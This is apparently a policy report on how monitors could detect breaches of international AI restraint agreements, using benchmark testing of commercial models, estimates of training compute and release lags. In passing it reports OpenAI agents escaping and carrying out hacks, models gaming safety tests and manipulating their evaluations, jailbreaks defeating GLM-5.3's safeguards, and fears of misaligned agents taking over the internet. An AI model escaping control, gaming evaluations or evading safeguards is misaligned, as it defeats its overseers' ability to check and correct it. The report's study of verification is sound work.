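# Detecting broken AI agreements: what commercial releases reveal and what state programs can hide

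## The argument, and what a monitor has to detect

States that fear the risks of advanced AI can make a restraint agreement, an international agreement that limits how its parties train, use or release AI, or how fast the technology advances. Defection is breaking the agreement, openly or in secret. The monitor is whoever tries to find out whether the parties comply, and may be a rival state, an international agency or an outside researcher.

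Specialists call the monitor's work verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines it loosely as any process through which the parties can judge one another's compliance. Some methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, need no help from the state being monitored. Others require that state to cooperate in showing that it is complying.

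Detecting violations matters because restraint puts whoever practices it alone at a disadvantage. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies this to the two countries. If American developers slow down while Chinese developers carry on, Washington may lose a very valuable strategic advantage. If Beijing holds its own developers back while believing that American labs are secretly pressing ahead, it has strong reason to defect. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The realistic aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the better strategy.

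### The argument in steps

One line of argument holds that this aim is much easier to reach with firms than with governments. It runs as follows:

1. An AI firm earns its money by selling the use of its models.
2. To sell, it needs customers, investors and recruits, and they need to know what the models can do.
3. A rival government can be a customer too, or can learn from people who are.
4. So a firm's capabilities become known, to rivals as well as to everyone else.
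5. A military or intelligence program has one buyer, which is also its owner, and it need not announce anything to anybody.
6. So a monitor will find out about cheating by firms sooner than about cheating by military and intelligence programs.

A monitor can collect information about commercial models without spies. A company that charges for a model has to let outsiders use it, and they publish test scores, compare it with competing products and complain when it fails. The company also has reason to show what its models can do, because investors want evidence before they put money in and engineers choosing between employers want to know who has the better models.

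The claim that a rival can be a customer is weaker than it was. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, meaning the most capable of the day. An order like that prevents a rival government from being a lawful customer. The rival can still read what permitted customers publish, but that is weaker evidence than it could get by questioning the model directly.

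Sales do not reveal an unreleased model, meaning a trained model that no outside customer can use, and a firm can get a great deal of value from one by using it for its own research. Fortune (2026) described such internal deployment as a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI, and linked a secret unreleased model to the hacks that OpenAI's escaped agents carried out that summer. The same article described a US review framework that reportedly includes a 30-day window before release. Under such a rule, even an honest firm would launch a model a month or more after it exists.

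The argument is correct that a military program *need not* announce anything, but it covers only the signals that a firm has to send out in order to succeed. A program with no customers still needs chips, electricity and skilled people, and each of these can leave traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, takes large-scale AI development to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

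### Two motives for defection

Profit-driven defection means breaking the agreement to earn money, and security-driven defection means breaking it to gain military or strategic advantage. According to the argument, a monitor should find profit-driven defection sooner because the two kinds of violator benefit at different times.

Suppose a firm trains a model that an agreement forbids. Training costs money, and the firm starts to earn money from the model only when customers start to use it. The monitor can then use it too, so the firm can't profit from the model without giving the monitor access.

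An intelligence agency with the same model, by contrast, might use it to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, which is most valuable while the rival doesn't know about it. A rival that found out would repair the weaknesses and perhaps build a matching model. So the agency has a strong reason to spend money hiding its breach of the agreement and no reason to reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats states as the main threat to an agreement, and plans for ones that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification.

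Firms can do work that serves strategic purposes as well as commercial ones. CFR also relayed a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen of its engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations. A covert state project, meaning AI development that a government directs and conceals, can run through a firm as well as an agency.

A firm can also break the agreement for profit without releasing the forbidden model. It might use that model only to speed up its own research, then sell a later model that the agreement permits. The argument then fails even for a profit-driven breach, the kind it is meant to cover. How often this would happen depends on how much value a firm can get from a model without selling it.

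### What the monitor wants to know

"Finding out" can mean learning that a project exists, how capable its models are, or how the developer made and used them. A monitor can learn one of these without the others. Satellite images of a new data center, for example, may suggest that a project exists without revealing its results. Once a model is on sale, anyone may be able to test it without learning how it was made.

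Baker and colleagues, writing for RAND, describe what a monitor would miss by checking only publicly available AI products. The monitor would not see large deployments that are not public-facing, such as a disinformation operation, a cyberattack campaign or an unsafe research project. A dishonest developer might also recognize a test and arrange for misleading answers, though Baker and colleagues add that recognizing a test may be difficult. Finally, a model's behavior does not show how it was trained. If a model is easy to misuse, a tester cannot readily tell whether someone removed its safeguards on purpose or whether they were poor to begin with.

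A single product can prove that a developer built something forbidden, but the absence of one proves very little, because a state that complies and a state that cheats successfully look the same to anyone watching only commercial releases. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the standing difficulties of AI verification.

### Which limits a product launch would expose

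How much a launch helps a monitor therefore depends on what the agreement limits. Negotiators could choose among at least five kinds of limit. The examples below are illustrative, and no state has accepted any of them.

| Limit on | Example of a rule | Would a product launch expose a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No sale of a frontier model above an agreed risk level | Yes, at once. The launch is the breach. |
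| Capability | No model may pass an agreed score on tests of, say, cyberattack skill | Mostly, for the model on sale, because the monitor can test it. Not for models the developer keeps. |
| Training compute | No training run above a set amount of computation | Weakly. A strong product hints at a large run but does not establish one. |
| Use of AI to build AI | AI systems may do no more than a set share of the research | Hardly at all. The product does not show who or what designed it. |
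| Rate of progress | Capability may rise by no more than a set amount each year | In part, and late. Launch dates show the pace of products, not of the models behind them. |

A launch exposes breaches of the limits on release and capability much better than breaches of the others, because release and capability are facts about the product customers receive, while the other limits concern what happened beforehand in the data center and the laboratory. Even a release rule can include a requirement that a launch doesn't reveal. Baker and colleagues give the example of states that permit wide deployment of a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks and judged them manageable. A launch shows that the model was deployed, but not that anyone evaluated it first.

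A developer can arrive at the same product by using more training compute than a rule allows, or by finding a better method and staying within the limit. Harack and colleagues deliberately start from the pessimistic assumption that better methods may sharply raise what a given amount of computation can achieve. If so, a product's quality becomes a less reliable guide to the size of its training run every year. Draft rules on training compute therefore call for evidence beyond the product. *Article IV* of the model treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency monitor training runs and demand saved copies of the model, including the final one.

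In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Limits on using AI to build AI address this worry. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The model treaty from If Anyone Builds It goes much further. Its *Article VIII* would restrict research that improves the methods for creating frontier models, along with advances in making AI chips. A laboratory could breach that article for years without producing anything to sell.

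Wagman proposes a rule partly about capability and partly about pace. The parties would agree on warning signs in advance and slow or pause specified development steps when the signs appeared. The suggested signs include AI taking over a quickly rising share of AI research, models finding cleverer ways to manipulate their own evaluations, models suddenly nearing dangerous skills in biology or hacking, a jump in a developer's use of computing power, and working practices that leave humans less able to see what AI systems are doing. Someone testing a product on sale would have a fair chance of noticing dangerous capabilities and some chance of noticing manipulated evaluations, but the other signs occur inside the developer's own buildings.

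Verifying inward-looking rules like these would depend mostly on other tools, which are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

### Detection probability, delay and false alarms

A monitor's methods can be good or bad in three separate ways. Detection probability is the chance that the monitor notices a violation within a stated period, if one is under way. Detection delay is the time between the start of a violation and when the monitor learns of it. A false alarm is a report of a violation when none has occurred.

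Detecting violations early conflicts with avoiding false accusations. A monitor that treats every surprisingly strong product as proof of an oversized training run will catch many oversized runs, but it will also accuse developers who merely found a better method. A monitor that waits for confirmation will accuse fewer innocent parties but detect violations later. False accusations can weaken the agreement, because a state that faces one may conclude that the agreement is a trap and leave. Baker and colleagues also note that inspection methods that rely on samples and approximations may be unable to distinguish small breaches from statistical noise.

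Averages are also misleading here, because a party that means to cheat will look for the route on which the monitor is least likely to catch it. The RAND paper points out that the detection probability of a whole scheme is therefore roughly that of its weakest part, with exceptions where small violations add up. A monitor that caught nearly every forbidden product would do little for an agreement if the most tempting violations never became products.

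Delay matters even when detection is certain. If a firm trains a forbidden model for three months, uses it internally for four and then puts it on sale, a monitor that relies on the launch learns of the breach seven months after it began. The four months are the release lag, the time between a model's first use inside a firm and its sale to the public. War on the Rocks, a US publication on defense and strategy, has asked whether AI verification would detect breaches soon enough to be useful. In his September essay, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, a seven-month delay could use up most of the warning time.

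### Where restraint stands in late 2026

The United States and China, the two states whose restraint would matter most, have no binding limit on AI between them. The pressure for one has come largely from inside the industry. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In his September essay, Amodei called for slower improvement, not a halt, and proposed three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. The second is coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries. The third is an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments that takes "seriously the challenges of verifying compliance." Amodei committed Anthropic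 to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

The United States and China plan to talk about AI but have not moved toward limiting it. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The official wordings quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) nearly match, except that the American text uses "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

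The channel, often called a hotline, is for warnings about accidents and other serious incidents. It does not oblige either side to report on its own compliance. Shortly before the November round of talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the arrangement included no commitment to slow AI development.

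Some coverage suggested that this had changed when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump spoke against global regulation of AI while Xi urged coordination on safety. A monitor also cannot check compliance with "minimum guardrails" that have no published terms.

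The most definite result came a day later, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By the end of the month neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Because the understanding is about how armed forces behave, no product launch could show either side breaking it.

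Researchers have begun studying how to verify a firmer agreement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by Chinese, American and other authors, describes mechanisms of varying maturity that the two countries might use to verify commitments on frontier AI. Shih, Song and colleagues say that finding mechanisms both governments would accept will take further research and testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

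## Testing a model that is on sale

Once a developer sells access to a model, a monitor can buy that access and run its own tests. Governments already test foreign models this way, although no restraint agreement yet requires it. The United States does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI examined four Chinese models between April and September 2026, one of them together with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). NIST has since renamed the center, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. Its work therefore gives a fair idea of how a rival state would check an agreement and how that state might be biased.

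### Access and the choice of tests

A monitor's access to a model depends on how the developer distributes it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights private and run the model on their own servers, and customers send requests to it over the internet.

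CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used both routes. CAISI queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, as a customer would. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. CAISI did not use Z.ai's online service and warned that tests there might have given different results.

A monitor is better off downloading a model than renting access to it, because the developer of a downloaded model can't watch the tests, change the model halfway through or withdraw it afterwards. A monitor that rents access to a closed model depends on the seller and on the seller's government, which can order the firm to cut off foreign users.

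A downloaded model performs badly if the tester sets it up incorrectly, and a monitor could mistake the tester's error for a weakness in the model. CAISI guarded against this by first reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. It also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers.

The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A monitor should choose them before seeing any results, since otherwise it could pick the ones that support its suspicions. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it committed in advance to all nine of its benchmarks, which covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

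Some of the tests should also be secret. A developer may train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score then overstates its ability. CAISI keeps one of its software tests, PortBench, private. It requires a model to rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

The private test made DeepSeek V4 Pro look considerably weaker than its developer's figures had implied. According to CAISI (2026), those figures put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had been released some two months earlier. V4 Pro did score within five points of Opus 4.6 on CAISI's three mathematics tests and two science tests. But on PortBench, the private test, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for the newer GPT-5.5. Across all the tests, CAISI placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.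 A monitor that relied on DeepSeek's announcement would have judged the model to be about six months more advanced than CAISI did.

### Drawing out the best performance

A rule that caps capability limits what a model *can* do, so a tester has to try hard to make the model succeed. Researchers call this elicitation. CAISI used a short instruction that Z.ai recommends for math problems, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI also set each model to its longest reasoning mode and gave it a large budget of text for the longer tasks.

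Repeated attempts also matter. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated network of about 20 company computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

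Suppose the model's true success rate is one in ten. A tester who tried once would see it fail 90% of the time. With ten tries, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the tester would still miss the ability about a third of the time. Failing a test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, though a single success is strong evidence that it has one. If an agreement banned models that could carry out such an attack, ten failures would not be enough to show that a model complied.

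Testers can also check safeguards, which would matter if a rule made them a condition of release. GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did little better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published the paper, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also suggest that Z.ai's safeguards are weak. A good result on such a test would give less assurance about an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards.

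### Comparing a model with the trend

A list of nine scores doesn't show how advanced a model is. CAISI combines them with a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

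A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results, then puts abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of a little under 30 points either way. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds about 14 times better. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

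To express differences in ability as time, CAISI plots each country's strongest models by release date and fits a straight line through them. It can then estimate when American models passed a new Chinese model's level. For the three models with exact dates, CAISI published its results one to five weeks after launch.

| Model | Released | Results published | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | May 1 | Overall, about 8 months behind the US frontier |
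| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | July 8 | Overall, level with a US model from December 2025; in cyber skills, with one from February 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 23 | Cyber skills only: above GLM-5.2, well below the newest US models |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | September 17 | Cyber skills only: the strongest open-weight model |

The testers published on Kimi K3 within a week, which made their results somewhat less precise. They could run only a selective set of tests because of how they had to host the model. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

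Outside checks broadly agree with CAISI's. UK AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. These figures suggest that the method can date a model to within a few months. That is accurate enough to place a firm relative to its rivals, but it is a large error if the agreement limits how much capability may rise in a year.

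Agreement among three Western testers doesn't rule out bias, because a Chinese monitor might choose different tests. When NIST published CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." A government that wants its own industry to look strong has a motive to rate rivals low. Under a restraint agreement, a government that wanted an excuse to leave would instead have a motive to rate them high. Publishing the method helps, because the other side can then repeat at least the public tests.

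### What a jump means

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous best, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a 5-point gain takes a little over four months.

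If the old record had stood for four months, Claude Fable 5.2's score would have been exactly on trend. If the record was only two months old, the trend would have predicted a gain of about 2.3 points, and the other 2.7 points would have come about two months early. Epoch judged that the score beat the earlier trend.

A monitor that sees a jump in performance should ask how the developer achieved it. The developer may simply have used more computing power. Performance improves fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates this with a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%. A firm that trains its next model in a large new data center should therefore produce a jump without any secret or broken rule. A better training method could do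 the same. So could a shorter release lag, because a firm that sells its newest model sooner than usual appears to speed up even though only its sales schedule has changed.

Even under a limit on the rate of progress, a jump is not necessarily a breach. If the rule allowed a rise of 14 points in any twelve months, a 5-point jump would use a little more than a third of that allowance, and the monitor would have to add up all the increases over the past year before accusing anyone.

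Some further checks require only other models on sale. If several developers improve at about the same time, a shared cause such as a new generation of chips becomes more likely, and a breach by one of them less likely. If a model improves on published tests but not on private ones, it may have been trained on the published questions. These checks don't reveal the size of the training run, which the monitor has to estimate in other ways.

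### Estimating size and computing cost

Published weights allow the most direct estimate. A model's size is the number of its parameters, the individual values among the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can count them. A standard approximation for the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and in that case only the active ones count. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

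As Amodei noted about the same model, an outsider can verify only part of that calculation: the model's size, but not the number of tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text, the training run would have been twice as large, but the published weights would look much the same.

Further training after the main phase is even harder to detect. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same 753-billion-parameter design as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it through more extensive training at that later stage. A monitor who checked only the model's size would have found no change.

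For a closed model, the monitor also has to estimate the size, and price and speed give some help. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it costs more to run and produces text more slowly on the same chips. A firm that isn't selling at a loss must spend less on each token than it charges, which limits the computation behind the token. Speed sets another limit, because a chip can do only so many operations a second. Both limits are loose, because a firm can accept losses to win customers or charge far more than its costs, and it can get faster output by spreading a model over more chips.

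Token prices can also be a poor guide to the cost of a task, because some models use far more text than others to reach an answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, for each new token of input, and less for each token of output. CAISI found that whole tasks cost between 53% less and 41% more with V4 Pro than with GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

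Knowledge tests also give a clue to a model's size, because larger models tend to retain more facts. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between size and accuracy on its knowledge test among open-weight models, whose sizes are public. When Claude Fable 5, a closed model, scored 40 on that test, 7 points above the previous leader, the firm inferred that it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, since better training data could also raise a model's score.

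Errors multiply when a monitor uses a model's size to estimate its training compute. If the monitor knows the model's active size to within a factor of two and the amount of training text to within a factor of three, its compute estimate could be six times too high or too low. An agreement with a sharp limit on training compute could not rely on such estimates, but a monitor could use them to decide which firms to examine first.

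### The reassessment of DeepSeek

The best-known case of a misleading cost estimate came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose training run the calculation above describes. It had put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, and many people concluded that a Chinese company had matched American models at a tiny fraction of the cost. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about 17% of its market value.

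The release was much less surprising on closer inspection. If a firm could have reached the frontier for $6 million, a monitor would have had reason for alarm, because a cap on training compute would have stopped very little and many small projects could have gone undetected.

Within about a week of R1's release, Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model. He put Sonnet's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars, well short of the billions in some commentary. Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier, and it was still notably better than V3 on many tests. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability normally falls by perhaps four times a year. He also assumed that V3 was worse than the American models by about a factor of two in training cost, which he called generous to DeepSeek. Together, these factors imply that a model like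 V3 should have cost about eight times less than American models from a year earlier. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million to $50 million, V3's $6 million is five to eight times less, which is on the trend or slightly short of it.

Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost and with some genuine engineering innovations. The $6 million covered only the final training run, for which DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips. Press reports that Amodei could not confirm put the company's total at about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. If those reports were right, the final run used about 4% of the company's chips, and someone studying the model on sale would have learned nothing about what the other 96% were doing.

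Amodei was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, some of the comparisons rested on Anthropic's internal tests, and he used the essay to argue for tighter US controls on chip exports. Independent testing later supported his main finding about quality. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. GovConExec reported that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The comparison included newer models on both sides and did not examine training costs, so it provides no outside check on Amodei's cost figures.

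### What a sale does not show

The product on sale may be weaker than the model behind it. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use alongside Mythos 5, which it kept from the general public. In an archived copy of the launch announcement, Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some sensitive requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

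This complicated independent testing. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, most evaluators used a route on which flagged requests were refused. They could then count the task as a failure or pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. For Fable 5.1, released in September, it found that weaker models produced about 4% of the output.

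Those shares are small for most customers, but a monitor has more reason to worry, because the safeguards act on requests that look dangerous, and an agreement would most likely limit the skills those requests call for. A model could score well below a cap on cyberattack skill because its safeguards passed the hardest cyber tasks to a weaker model.

CAISI avoided the problem by testing American models with these outer safeguards switched off, in versions that the public can't use. This requires the developer's cooperation, which an American agency can get from American firms but a Chinese monitor probably could not. American testers can examine the full ability of China's open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, while Chinese testers can test the best American models only with the safeguards on. An agreement that relied on product testing would need to give both sides access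 to versions without the safeguards.

Another difficulty is that a developer can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation, and so gain abilities that the rival paid to develop. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a monitor that estimated the computing power used to train a Chinese model from the model's abilities would get too high a figure, and might accuse a firm of an oversized training run that never took place.

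Sources disagree about how well copied models perform. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that they did not match the full performance of the original but could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) argued that this was no longer consistently true. GLM-5.1, allegedly a copy of Opus 4.6, beat it on a private test of finding and exploiting real software weaknesses. This is only one model on one company's test, but it suggests that a monitor can't dismiss a strong result merely because it suspects copying. For a cap on capability, it doesn't matter how the model got its ability.

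Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had almost caught up within a few months with American ones in recognizing tests.

### Open sales and secret cheating

Commerce exposes cheating only if selling a product reveals what matters about it. In two cases from other industries, firms sold products to anyone who wanted them and still hid for years that they were breaking the rules.

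Volkswagen began selling a new line of diesel cars in the United States in 2008. American regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published routine. Volkswagen's software recognized the routine from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

Researchers outside the government made the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, expected American diesel cars to be clean and wanted to present them as an example for Europe. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 put portable emissions equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. The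 group published the results in May 2014.

Even then, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that the update had not fixed the problem. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. That was about seven years after the first sales and 16 months after publication. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

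Anyone could have bought one of these cars and measured its exhaust on the road. The official test failed because Volkswagen knew its routine in advance, and the engineers succeeded by measuring the car in conditions the company had not prepared for. CAISI's private benchmarks work similarly, because developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen.

The second case is closer to a restraint agreement because it involved an international treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, to end worldwide by 2010. Countries reported that it had, but some Chinese factories kept using newly made CFC-11 in foam that they sold openly to the building trade.

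Researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration detected the breach by measuring trace gases at stations around the world. They saw that CFC-11 was disappearing more slowly than it should have been. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues published *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* in *Nature*. They estimated that emissions after 2012 were about 25% higher than before and traced the increase to eastern Asia, but could not name a country.

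Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had confirmed to its investigators that they used CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to attribute at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level.

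The monitors thus needed about six years to establish that someone was breaking the treaty, but only two more months to identify factories. It helped them greatly that the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a station on another continent can measure it. A forbidden training run leaves no such trace in the air. Like the foam makers' breach, it would happen during production, and a customer who tested only how well the finished product worked would have no reason to suspect it.

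## Estimating what a firm holds back

Tests of a product on sale don't reveal whether the firm has kept a better model for itself. To estimate how much better such a model might be, a monitor needs to know the firm's release lag (the time from first internal use to public sale) and how fast its models are improving. Public records contain some evidence about both.

### Measuring the release lag

The end of the lag is easy to date because firms announce their launches. The best public record of its start is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Developers often mention in these reports that their staff used the model before launch, but they seldom say when that use began.

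Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) collected some of the available dates in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter since then, citing GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before its launch in August 2025. They acknowledge that OpenAI may have been testing it for longer, so three weeks is a minimum and weak evidence that lags are shrinking. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), OpenAI also had a model that month that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it would not release for months.

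*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated 2026), a legal commentary, quotes similar statements about newer models. Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 (copies saved at successive points in training), and more staff adopted it over time. Anthropic also made substantial use of Opus 4.7 before release, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-5.5 that was not yet final. None of the quoted statements gives a start date for this use.

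Staff usually first try a model as an unfinished snapshot, which makes "first use" harder to define. Counting the lag from an early snapshot overstates how long the firm held back a finished product, but it is still the right measure for a monitor who wants to know when the firm began to benefit from the model.

A monitor can sometimes narrow down when a firm could have started using a model internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training text ends. This version can't have existed before June, and Anthropic launched it on September 1, so staff can have used it for about three months at most before launch. They may have used an earlier version for longer if Anthropic added the newer text to a model it already had.

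| Model | First internal use | Release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before launch | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| GPT-5 | At least three weeks before launch | August 2025 | 3 weeks or more |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Before launch, no date | 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | 6 weeks to partners; no general sale |
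| Claude Fable 5 | Before launch, no date | June 9, 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 or later | September 1, 2026 | About 3 months at most |

The measurable lags run from a few weeks to about six months, but they come from firms that chose to publish a date or a clue. The firms with the longest lags may have published neither.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with an exact starting date, February 24, when staff began using it. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a check it had never done before.

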